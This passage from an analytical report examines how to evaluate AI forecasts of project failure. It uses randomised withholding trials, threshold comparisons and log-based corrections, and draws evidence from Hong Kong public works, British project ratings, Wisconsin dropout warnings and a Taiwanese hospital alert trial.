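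WHIZ's estimate was accurate, but its project took 928 more man-days (36%) than COCOMO's to produce the same software, although it finished 73 days sooner. Abdel-Hamid did not define how large an overrun would count as failure. If NASA had allowed a 10% overrun on cost and time, the WHIZ project would have succeeded and the COCOMO project would have failed, despite using less labour. A sponsor with a fixed launch date might pay for the extra labour, but neither set of error figures would help with that decision.

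A single simulated project is enough to show that testing tools on old projects can lead people to choose the wrong one, even when the test data are perfectly accurate.

### A trial with 200 projects

A simulation can run the same project twice. With real projects, the nearest substitute is to compare two groups that differ only by chance.

Suppose a national authority has 200 projects that its model puts at a 60% risk of failure. It releases the forecasts for 100 of them, chosen at random, to their boards. It seals the other 100 forecasts, and those projects carry on with their usual reviews and audits. Of the warned projects, 36 fail, compared with 60 of those whose forecasts stayed sealed.

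| | Forecast released | Forecast withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 36 | 60 |
| Brier score of the 60% forecast | 0.288 | 0.240 |

The withheld group shows that the model's 60% forecast was right. An auditor who saw only the warned projects would conclude that the model overestimates the risk, because only 36% of them failed. With 100 projects, the check against the withheld group is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. It also covers only one forecast level, so the authority would have to include projects with forecasts of 20% or 80% to learn whether the model can distinguish safe projects from risky ones.

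The difference between the groups, 24 points, estimates the effect of the warnings. Chance could have put a few more doomed projects in one group than in the other, so the estimate needs a margin of error. Its standard error is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.069

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 37 points. The warnings almost certainly reduced failures, but the size of the reduction is still fairly uncertain.

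To find out whether the reduction was worth its cost, the authority has to price both the failures and the rescues. At 10 million euros per failure, 24 fewer failures save 240 million. If 60 of the warned boards paid 1.5 million each for a rescue team, the rescues cost 90 million and the net gain is 150 million. With the interval of 11 to 37 points, the net gain is between 20 million and 280 million. If each rescue cost 3 million instead, the bottom of the range would be a loss of 70 million, so the authority would know that the warnings prevent failures without knowing whether they save money.

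The authority should compare all 100 warned projects with all 100 others, including the warned projects whose boards ignored the warning. Comparing the 60 rescued projects with the 40 warned projects that carried on is unreliable because the boards chose which projects to rescue, and they may have chosen the worst ones or those with the most persuasive sponsors. If the warnings worked only through the rescues, the 24-point difference means that each rescue cut the risk of failure by 40 points on average (24 / 0.6). If the forecast also led some engineers to resign, the 40-point figure is wrong, but the 24-point difference still measures the overall effect of the warnings.

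The authority also has to set the limits that define failure for each project before the draw. Otherwise a warned board could raise its project's budget, and the project would count as a prevented failure if it stayed within the new limit.

A trial with 20 projects in each group would be too small to be much use. At the same failure rates, its margin of error is about 30 points, so the interval runs from 6 points of harm to 54 points of benefit. It would detect a real 24-point effect only about a third of the time. The authority needs about 64 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the forecasts only cut the failure rate from 60% to 50%, it would need about 385 in each group.

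### The same design in a courtroom

Researchers ran a trial of this kind with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a recommendation and computer-generated scores for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the 2020 paper on the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges.

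*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge had. The recommendations therefore changed some decisions, but the judge was wrong about as often with them as without. A decision counted as wrong if the judge demanded bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or released someone who would not behave well.

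A forecasting vendor could truthfully report from such a trial that its product changed what decision makers did, but the buyer should still ask what happened after those decisions.

### Other designs

Many organisations will not withhold warnings at random, and some cannot. The alternatives rest on more assumptions or answer fewer of the questions.

| Design | How it works | What it can measure | What it assumes |
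|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model makes forecasts before launch and nobody sees them | Accuracy on unwarned risk | Projects and usual reviews stay much the same after launch |
| Random withholding | Chance decides which boards see their forecasts | Accuracy on unwarned risk; effect of warnings | Warnings do not affect the withheld projects |
| Staggered introduction | Departments start using the model at different times | Effect of warnings | Without the model, failure rates in early and late departments would have moved in parallel |
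| Threshold comparison | An analyst compares projects just above and just below the level that triggers a flag | Effect of the flag on projects near that level | Nobody can push a score across the line, and nothing else changes there |
| Adjustment from logs | An analyst corrects statistically for who was warned and who acted | Possibly both | The log holds everything that influenced both the response and the result |

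**Silent running** is the easiest to arrange, and any buyer can ask for it, but it is slow. An authority that waits for thirty-month projects to finish will have no warnings for more than two years, though it can get some results within months by starting with projects that are already near their end. Staff may also find it hard to keep quiet about a sealed 95% forecast, so it is best if no one can open the file.

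**Staggered introduction** suits an organisation that was going to install the system gradually anyway. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) suggests choosing at random who gets access early. If the order isn't random, an analyst can compare how failure rates change in departments with and without the system. Suppose the rate falls from 50% to 35% in the departments that start early, and from 50% to 45% over the same period in those still waiting. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, because 5 of the 15 would probably have happened without the system. The comparison is less accurate for long projects, since a project already under way when its department joins gets warnings for only part of its life.

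**A threshold comparison** compares projects just below and just above the forecast risk at which boards get a flag, since these projects are otherwise nearly the same. If the flag comes at 50%, and 25 of the 50 projects just below the line fail against 15 of the 50 just above it, the flag seems to have cut the failure rate by about 20 points. An organisation rarely has that many projects so close to one line. Including forecasts from 40% to 60% brings in more projects, but then the analyst has to allow for the higher risk of the flagged ones. The analyst also can't infer from this comparison how a flag affects a project at 90%. If boards can see the percentages too, they may also react to a forecast of 49%, and the comparison will understate the forecasts' effect.

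The UK guidance includes another option for boards that refuse to go without forecasts. Every board gets the system, and a randomly chosen group also gets encouragement or training to use it. For instance, an analyst could visit half the boards and go through the forecast with them. That trial measures the effect of the visits, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of the forecasts, so it needs more projects.

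### What an analyst can recover from the logs

If every board receives every forecast, the analyst has no comparison group and must work from the logs alone. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients the model flags, fewer of those patients are readmitted, so the model looks less accurate than it is.

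One remedy is to look at the projects where nobody acted and give more weight to the kinds that are rare among them. Suppose 100 projects each have a 60% forecast. Half have a difficult supplier and a true risk of 80%, and the other half have a true risk of 40%, so the forecast is right on average. Boards rescue 45 of the projects with difficult suppliers and 15 of the others. Among the 40 they leave alone, 4 of the 5 with difficult suppliers fail, as do 14 of the other 35. The failure rate is therefore 18 in 40, or 45%, which makes the forecast seem too high. But if the analyst counts each of the 5 ten times, to represent all 50 projects of that kind, and each of the 35 about 1.4 times, the rate is 60%.

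The correction is fragile, since one failure more or fewer among those 5 projects would change the result by 10 points. If boards had rescued all 50, there would be no projects left to count, and Feng and colleagues warn that such gaps are more likely when the model is accurate. If nobody had recorded which suppliers were difficult, no test on the data would have shown the analyst that a correction was needed. The method also assumes that a warning has no effect on a project that carries on, which is wrong if the warning drove people away.

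Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked whether one can determine from logs what would have happened if the model had given a different forecast. Their method trains a second model to predict the result from both the project's features and the original forecast. They proved that this method generally fails if the original model always gives the same forecast to projects with the same features.

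Suppose a model's forecast of failure rises by 10 percentage points for each late milestone, but the failure rate in the log rises by only 6. Each late milestone may really add 10 points of risk, with the warning removing 4 of them, or it may add only 6, with the warning having no effect. Under either explanation, 36% of projects with six late milestones would fail. Since all of those projects received the same 60% forecast, no amount of this data can show which explanation is right.

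Randomly varying the forecasts would distinguish the two explanations. If some projects with six late milestones were given a 70% forecast instead, 32% of them would fail under the explanation in which warnings work, and 36% under the other. To detect this 4-point gap reliably, the authority would need about 2,200 projects at each figure. Withholding the forecast requires far fewer projects because it produces a 24-point gap.

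Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found two other situations in which the logs are enough to measure a forecast's effect: when the forecasting model is more complicated than the true relationship between features and results, and when forecasts come in steps, such as red, amber and green. Risk usually changes gradually as a project's features change, so a sudden change in results at the boundary between amber and red must come from the rating. Both cases require that the forecast's effect not depend on the project's features. That is doubtful for projects, because a warning helps far more when a rescue team can fix the problem.

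The tests used simulated outcomes based on American census data, usually with 200,000 records. When the conditions held, the second model was good at predicting the outcomes a new forecasting model would lead to. When they didn't hold, including the old forecasts made its predictions worse than leaving them out. An authority that finishes only a dozen projects a year should keep these logs, but it shouldn't expect them to replace a trial.

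### Few projects and slow results

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, NISTA, oversees the government's largest projects and has its own AI early warning system. According to its *Major Projects Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), its portfolio had 189 projects on 31 March 2026 and about 80 the next day, when the government narrowed the criteria for inclusion. Even if all 80 had a 60% risk of failure and half of them got no warnings, the margin of error on a 24-point effect would be about 21 points. Far fewer would have a risk that high in practice. Only 18% of the 189 had a red rating, which signals significant problems that need urgent attention. The official responsible for each project supplies the rating, unless NISTA has recently reviewed or supported the project and gives its own.

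The projects also take a long time, averaging 7.3 years for changes to government services, 10.7 for information technology and 20.3 for military equipment. A trial that waited for final results could last longer than several generations of the model.

Authorities can pool their projects, or run the trial on smaller units such as work packages that last a few months. They can also measure an earlier outcome than failure, such as cost growth over the following year, if the figures come from payments and not from the team's own reports. Cost growth is also a quantity, so it provides more information about each project than whether it failed. Recording each project's size, type and condition before the draw helps too, because the analyst can then remove some of the variation unrelated to the warnings.

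Whatever the unit, the computer should assign each one to a group once and keep it there, because a project whose board saw the forecast in March can't be counted as unwarned in April.

### Staff who work on both groups

Trials of this kind are reliable only if warning one project has no effect on the others. This condition is routinely broken in organisations that share specialists between projects. In the 200-project trial, suppose the rescue teams had come from projects whose warnings were withheld, and this had raised failures among those projects from 60 to 65. The trial would show an effect of 29 points, but the warnings would have prevented 24 failures and caused 5, a net reduction of only 19. A trial can also understate the effect if a board that receives a warning about one project starts checking its others more carefully.

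Drawing lots by department instead of by project helps if each department has its own staff, but it reduces the effective sample size because projects in the same department tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 departments of ten projects each and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same department, the 200 projects provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The authority should record staff transfers whichever method it uses.

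### Whether withholding is acceptable

In the 200-project trial, sealing 100 forecasts led to 24 extra failures and a net loss of 150 million euros. The failures affected patients and taxpayers who had no say in which forecasts were sealed.

Doctors face a more serious version of this problem. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses withholding risk scores from some patients. The usual justification for a medical trial is equipoise, meaning that informed people are unsure whether the treatment helps. For a risk score, equipoise can last only until someone shows that the score works. The best time for a trial of project forecasts is therefore when the forecasts are introduced, before boards come to rely on them.

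Chislett and colleagues compare two systems. One estimates the chance that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor who doesn't see the score can still examine the patient and offer the same care, and any harm is likely to be small and slow, so withholding the score may be defensible. The other system updates hospital staff every fifteen minutes on which patients may be developing sepsis. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics. By the same reasoning, an authority could seal the forecast for a new payroll system, but not one that bears on the safety of a dam or a signalling system.

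Asking boards to volunteer to go without a forecast avoids the problem of consent, but it makes the comparison less reliable, because boards that volunteer probably differ from the rest. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that refusing to withhold scores can be the less ethical choice, because withholding them harms a limited group, while an inaccurate score harms everyone who depends on it.

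A few precautions reduce the harm. The computer should seal only the score, not the facts behind it, so that anyone who learns that a supplier is insolvent still tells the board. An independent person can check the results partway through and stop the trial if the warnings are clearly working. If the authority has only enough rescue teams for half of its troubled projects, it can assign them at random. Half the projects would have gone without a team anyway, so the lottery does no extra harm unless experienced managers would have chosen better.

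### Counting cancelled projects

Suppose the boards receive warnings about 100 projects and cancel 30 of them, and 14 of the other 70 fail. The failure rate is 20% if an analyst counts only the projects that continued, and 44% if cancellations count as failures. Suppose also that warnings were withheld for another 100 projects, of which 60 failed and none were cancelled. The warnings then cut the failure rate by 40 percentage points on the first measure and 16 on the second.

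The 40-point figure is misleading because it compares all the projects whose forecasts were withheld with only the 70 warned projects that survived, after the boards had presumably cancelled some of the worst. The 16-point figure compares the full randomly chosen groups, so it is the right one if failure includes abandonment. But it counts stopping a hopeless project in month ten as no better than letting it run to the end.

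The trial does limit how many projects the warnings could have saved. Leaving chance aside, about 60 of the 100 warned projects would have failed without a warning. If all 30 cancelled projects were among them, 30 of the remaining 70 would have failed. Only 14 did, so the warnings saved 16. If none of the 30 cancelled projects would have failed, the warnings saved 46 but also led boards to cancel 30 sound projects. The trial cannot show where between these extremes the true figures lie. Ben-Michael and colleagues had the same problem in Dane County, where nobody could observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

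Money is a better measure here than a count. The records system needs another 37 million euros, so cancelling it loses 8 million if the finished system would have been worth 45 million, and saves 7 million if it would have been worth only 30 million. Adding up these figures for the 30 cancelled projects shows roughly what the cancellations achieved. Someone independent should estimate the remaining cost and the value of the finished project before the decision, because a board that has just cancelled a project has a strong motive to think it was worthless.

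Projects can also drop out of the records without anyone cancelling them. Of the 42 that left NISTA's portfolio in the year to March 2026, 26 had delivered their objectives, 7 closed early, 8 no longer met the criteria and 1 was replaced by a different project. An analyst who ignored the early closures would miss about a fifth of the 33 projects that either delivered or closed early. The portfolio then shrank by more than half. NISTA still expects projects that need Treasury approval to share their data, according to its announcement *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* (2026). A trial should follow every project from the draw to a fixed date, regardless of who is supervising it by then.

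### Records to keep from the first day

All of these methods require a log, and much of what belongs in one cannot be reconstructed later. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard public datasets rarely include the forecasts that people received.

| Record | What to write down | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The figure, the date, the model version, the inputs as they stood that day, and which risk the figure describes | Checking accuracy |
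| Release | Who saw the forecast and when, including leaks | Separating warned from unwarned projects |
| Assignment | The project's group, its chance of being in that group, and any flag threshold in force | Estimating the effect |
| Baseline | The approved budget, deadline, promised benefits and failure limits | Stopping later changes from turning failures into successes |
| Usual practice | The reviews and audits that the project would have had anyway | Defining "unwarned" |
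| Response | What the board did, when, why and at what cost, including decisions to do nothing | Working out whether the warnings paid |
| Transfers | Staff and money moved between projects | Finding harm to other projects |
| Ending | Final cost, date and benefits, or for a cancelled project, the money spent, the remaining cost and the expected benefit | Counting results the same way in every group |

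The log should include forecasts of low risk as well as alarms, because a list of warnings can't show which failures the model missed. It should be stored where neither the project team nor the vendor can edit it. The inputs are the easiest part to lose, because many project systems overwrite last month's figures with this month's. The forecasting system therefore has to save its own copy each time it runs.

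## What deployed warning systems have shown

Warning systems already run in public works, government, schools and hospitals. Their records document the accuracy of the forecasts much better than how people responded to them, and few include a comparison with projects, pupils or patients that had no warning.

### Hong Kong's public works

Hong Kong's Development Bureau, the department responsible for public works, has an AI warning system called the Project Supervision System. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects built it with the bureau, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) describe in *AI in Action*. Unusually, Hong Kong's average project finished 15% under budget, and only one in ten needed more than the approved estimate. But a few flagship projects had overrun badly enough to embarrass the government, and others tied up money that could have paid for more projects.

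The system's developers used payment records covering 450 billion Hong Kong dollars of spending and 2,700 project-years (a project-year is one year of one project). *Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Britain's Association for Project Management, describes the method most fully. The system measures each year's spending as a percentage of the project's final cost and of its originally planned cost. Spending patterns differed between buildings up to 150 metres tall and taller ones. For other works, such as roads and sewers, the dividing line was a planned duration of six years.

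The system then flags projects whose spending is unusual compared with that of past projects. A project at the 95th percentile has outspent 95% of past projects.

| Flag | Spending compared with past projects | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 30th to 70th percentile | Nobody beyond the usual managers |
| Amber | 5th to 30th, or 70th to 95th percentile | Heads of departments, who take recovery action |
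| Red | Below the 5th or above the 95th percentile | Senior leaders, at regular meetings chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) |

If current projects spend money as past ones did, these rules will flag 10% of them red and 50% amber on any one measure. In a portfolio of 500 projects, that is 50 red and 250 amber. But only about 50 of the 500 would go over budget at Hong Kong's usual rate, so at least 250 of the 300 flagged projects would stay within budget, though some might finish late. A flag therefore shows that a project is worth checking, but not that it has a high chance of failing.

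A red flag can also mean that a project is spending too little. The APM article describes a project that had an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion and was planned to take three and a half years. After one year, it had used 29% of its time but only 1% of its money. The team expected spending to catch up later, and the flag gave senior officials a reason to ask how that would happen.

The article then gives the same project's budget as HK$4.0 billion and the AI's forecast of its final cost as HK$5.1 billion. That forecast is 2% below the first budget but 28% above the second, so it could mean the project will finish within budget or fail badly. The smaller budget might exclude contingency, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The example shows how a flag prompts people to discuss a project, but it isn't evidence that the cost forecast was accurate.

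### What the Hong Kong figures can support

In the most striking published result, the AI got red overspend flags right 69% of the time, compared with 3% for flags assigned at random. This could mean either that 69% of the projects flagged for overspending went on to overspend, or that the system flagged 69% of the projects that overspent. A buyer needs both percentages. Suppose 30 projects in a thousand have a serious overspend. On the first reading, the system raises few false alarms but might miss most of the 30. On the second, it catches about 21 of them but might raise ten false alarms or two hundred.

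The later version of the system forecasts final costs with a deep neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations. It uses only three inputs: the percentage of progress, the duration planned at the final investment decision, and spending so far as a percentage of the approved budget. Its error on the cost of the whole portfolio was ±8%.

An error measured on a whole portfolio can hide large errors on single projects. If the network's forecast is 30% too high for one project and 30% too low for another of the same cost, the portfolio error is zero. Such a forecast would be good enough for planning the total budget, but not for overseeing either project. The network also has to beat a much simpler forecast to be worth having. Since the average Hong Kong project finishes 15% under budget, cutting every approved budget by 15% would probably give a figure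 close to the portfolio's total cost. Neither account reports a test against that forecast. *AI in Action* reports that the system was as accurate as the best human cost estimates, which would be useful if the system is cheaper, but is not an improvement in accuracy.

A reader, Ian Heptinstall, asked in a comment on the APM article how the system compared with earned value management, and that comparison is also missing. Earned value management is an older method that uses much the same data. It compares the planned value of the work done so far with its actual cost and with the schedule.

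Both the 69% and the ±8% appear to come from tests on past records. The only result reported from actual use is that the bureau "optimized project budget allocations" by 10%, saving nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. This probably means that the bureau set aside less money, not that the projects cost less to build. Suppose a project has a budget of 100 and costs 85. Cutting the budget to 90 frees 10 for another project, but the first still costs 85. Anyone who knew about the 15% average could have made the same cut without AI. The cut also makes failure more likely, since a project that costs 95 would now be over budget.

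Freeing idle money is a benefit, but to credit the warnings with preventing overruns, the bureau would have to compare the final costs of flagged projects with those of similar projects that nobody flagged or reviewed. The accounts contain no such comparison, and the people who wrote them are not independent. Oxford Global Projects published the white paper, and one of its five authors, Ricky Lau Chun-kit, is evidently the current Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), who chairs the meetings on red projects. Another, Karlene Agard, appears to have written the APM article.

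The bureau has since moved towards a wider data platform. In *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* (Thian, 2025), the bureau's Frankie Fung describes a system, launched in 2022 and upgraded in 2024, that combines records on more than 200 projects worth HK$600 billion and is used by over 700 officials. Fung's examples include AI that checks payment patterns and progress for early signs of overruns and delays. This sounds like the Project Supervision System or a later version of it, but the article does not name that system or report any results.

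The Development Bureau's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026), a circular Lau signed in March 2026, makes AI compulsory in larger public works contracts. It applies to consultancies above HK$15 million and works contracts above HK$30 million put out from 1 June 2026, with exemptions such as for projects with little technical content. The circular cites successful pilots in design, searching for information and checking documents. It does not mention failure forecasts, so it is evidence of official enthusiasm for AI in construction but not of whether the warnings worked.

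### Britain's red, amber and green ratings

The British government has rated its largest projects for over a decade, mostly by human judgement. A green rating means successful delivery is highly likely, and amber means it is achievable but faces significant issues. Red has had more than one meaning. Highways Magazine's *NISTA govt major projects rated unachievable* quotes a definition in which success "appears to be unachievable" because of major issues that do not look resolvable. APM's *From transparency to transformation* describes a red project as one that cannot be delivered without changes to its scope, approach or resources.

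When a red project recovers, whether the rating was wrong depends on what red means. If it means that the problems cannot be resolved, the recovery proves the rating wrong. If it means that the project will fail unless something changes, a recovery after a change of plan is consistent with the rating. The second meaning forecasts only what happens if the project carries on as before, so nobody can score it without knowing whether the project did.

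Successive annual reports give the following totals. The first two rows come from *Government Major Projects Portfolio grows for third year running* (Markson, 2023), the third from *GMPP* (Markson, 2025), the fourth from Civil Service World's *Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2025), and the last from NISTA's ratings for March 2026.

| Reporting year | Projects | Red | Share red |
|---|---|---|---|
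| 2021–22 | 235 | 27 | 11% |
| 2022–23 | 244 | 23 | 9% |
| 2023–24 | 227 | 27 | 12% |
| 2024–25 | 213 | 31 | 15% |
| 2025–26 | 189 | 34 | 18% |

(The later of Markson's two articles puts the 2022–23 figure at 24.)

Complete recoveries within a year seem rare. NISTA reports that of the 31 projects rated red at the start of the year to March 2026, one went to green during the year. Another 18 projects went from amber to green. The recovery rate would be higher if it included moves from red to amber, such as the Ajax armoured vehicle programme's in 2022–23, but an amber project still has serious problems.

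Even a high recovery rate would not show that the ratings helped. Some projects are rated red at an unusually bad moment, perhaps just after a supplier has collapsed, and would look better a year later whatever their rating. Red projects may also get more money or a new manager because their departments already knew about the trouble. The ratings are also only opinions, usually those of the official responsible for the project, who has reasons to see improvement.

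The rising share of projects rated red doesn't show that the ratings failed. BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* reports that NISTA attributes the latest figure to changes in which projects are in the portfolio. When healthy projects finish and leave, the red share rises even if no project has got worse.

Departments see the ratings long before the public does. Markson reported the 2023–24 ratings in January 2025, about ten months after that year ended. A supplier that learns about a red rating from the news may therefore raise its prices for a project that has already recovered.

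The government has a long series of warnings, but without knowing how the projects ended, it can't say how often a red-rated project fails. The National Audit Office's *Projects leaving the Government Major Projects Portfolio* (2018) found that 176 projects had left without an exit review to confirm that they were working and achieving benefits. Of the 48 projects the auditors examined, 34 (71%) had delivered their intended outputs, such as a finished road or a working computer system. This is a looser test than meeting stated limits on cost, time and benefit. The National Audit Office's *Delivering major projects in government* described the impact of central oversight as unclear.

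### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools have better records because there are many pupils and nearly every pupil has a clear outcome, graduating on time or not. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied a statewide system that forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating from high school within the usual four years. Failure here means not graduating on time. The study covers about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils, most aged 13 or 14.

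The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. Its AUC was 0.80, which means it had an 80% chance of giving a randomly chosen graduate a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate. Guessing would give 50%.

The forecast chances of graduating were far too low. White pupils with a forecast of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Help prompted by the warnings could explain part of this 45-point gap, which would make the forecasts partly self-defeating, but the study's estimate of the effect of a high-risk label is at most about 12 percentage points. Most of the gap was therefore forecasting error, unless the help worked several times better for these pupils than for those near the threshold.

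The error also differed by race. Non-White pupils with the same 80% graduation rate received forecasts nearer 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out. The same could happen to projects if one department's forecasts are more exaggerated than another's, and a single calibration figure for the whole portfolio could hide the difference.

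Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the labels with a threshold comparison. The system labelled pupils high risk if their forecast chance of graduating was below about 75.5%, and low risk if it was above about 81.5%.

| Change of label | Pupils near the line | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
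| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade and labels 11% of them high risk. If the label raised the graduation rate of all those pupils by 4.8 points, the increase estimated for pupils near the cutoff, about 340 more would graduate each year. The ends of the interval give a range from about 140 fewer graduates to 830 more. The study therefore can't rule out that the labels had no effect, even though it included only districts that looked at the forecasts at least once a year.

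About two-thirds of districts did so. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but let them decide what to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which dates the system from 2012 to 2023, nobody systematically collected data on the help pupils received. So if the labels had no effect, the state cannot tell whether schools ignored them, lacked the staff to act on them or tried things that didn't work. Each problem needs a different fix, and only the fix for the first has much to do with the warning.

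Two randomised trials of similar school warning systems had modest results. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils, in which about half the schools received a warning system. According to a summary by Perdomo and colleagues, those schools had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. The schools had considerable trouble implementing the system. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

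### Whether individual forecasts were needed

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a forecast for each pupil. They trained two models on data from about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, including test scores and absences, while the other used only facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size, spending and average income.

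Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the group the simpler model rated most at risk. The full model was better at finding likely dropouts, but many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time. If tutoring raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, tutoring either group produces the same number of extra graduates.

That conclusion depends on the tutoring working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Perdomo and colleagues think the simpler model's group might respond better, since its pupils had higher attendance and test scores. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

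An organisation can run the same check on its projects in an afternoon. If most failures come from two departments, or from projects with no agreed design, a list of those projects may be nearly as useful as an expensive model. The list may also help the organisation find a better remedy. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. A school can be given smaller classes or better buildings, which warnings about individual pupils would not provide. If a department's projects all run late because it takes nine months to sign a contract, speeding up contracts would help more than a monthly forecast for each project.

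### Accurate medical models that do harm

In Wisconsin, an accurate ranking did not guarantee a clear benefit. A model's ranking can even become more accurate because using the model causes harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. The paper relies on mathematical proof and simulation and uses no patient data.

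Their main example is a cancer centre that gives all its end-stage patients radiotherapy and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and reserves treatment for those with the best outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

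Some invented figures show what happens to the model's score. Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would mistake this for an improvement.

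A model's measured performance falls when effective help goes to the projects with the worst forecasts. Suppose half of an authority's projects have a 60% risk of failure and half have 20%. A model that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of about 0.71. If the board intervenes in all the high-risk projects and cuts their risk to 20%, the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing. If the authority then replaced the model for poor performance, it would lose the warnings that had prompted the board to intervene.

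Checking a model's calibration after deployment can reveal that outcomes have changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive once it is in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where the treatment made no difference. If a model forecasts the risk that would exist without a warning and stays calibrated in use, as vendors like to promise, its warnings have achieved nothing.

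These proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Under those conditions, whether the AUC rises or falls shows whether the new policy did harm. Project boards had always rescued some projects and not others, so an authority cannot infer the effect from the change in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

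A harmful forecast can also keep anyone from noticing that it is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses an artificial lung to patients with a forecast chance of survival below 10%. The machines improve, but the excluded patients never receive them, so their recorded survival stays low. Similarly, if a ministry refuses to fund any project of a certain type and better software later makes such projects much safer, the ministry will have no recent examples that show the improvement.

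### A hospital alert that reduced deaths

Warnings can also work. In a trial in Taiwan, published by Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in 2024, an AI system read hospital patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, and the warnings reduced deaths from any cause within 90 days.

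In the group with alerts, 3.6% of patients died, compared with 4.3% in the group without them, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. Allowing for chance, the alerts reduced the rate of death by between 1% and 30%, so they very probably helped, though possibly only a little. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms. Their rate of death was 31% lower with the alerts, and they received more intensive care.

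That last detail makes the result much easier to believe, because the trial shows the warning, a change in what doctors did and a change in patients' outcomes. The Wisconsin records show the label and whether students graduated, but not what happened in between.

### How far these results apply to projects

| System | Accuracy | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong public works | 69% on red overspend flags; ±8% on portfolio cost | Senior officials review amber and red projects | Smaller budgets; effect on final costs unknown |
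| British project ratings | Unknown, since many projects left without an exit review | Varies; departments receive central support | Unknown |
| Wisconsin schools | AUC of 0.80, but forecasts far too gloomy | Two-thirds of districts looked; nobody recorded what they did | +4.8 points, with an interval of −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Taiwanese hospital alert | Mattered less here, because the trial measured deaths directly | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Deaths fell from 4.3% to 3.6% |

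The two project systems have the weakest evidence of effect. However, Hong Kong has the clearest rule for who must respond to a warning, which Wisconsin lacked. A buyer would do well to copy the rule because it makes it likely that somebody with authority will read the warning, though nobody has shown what effect that has.

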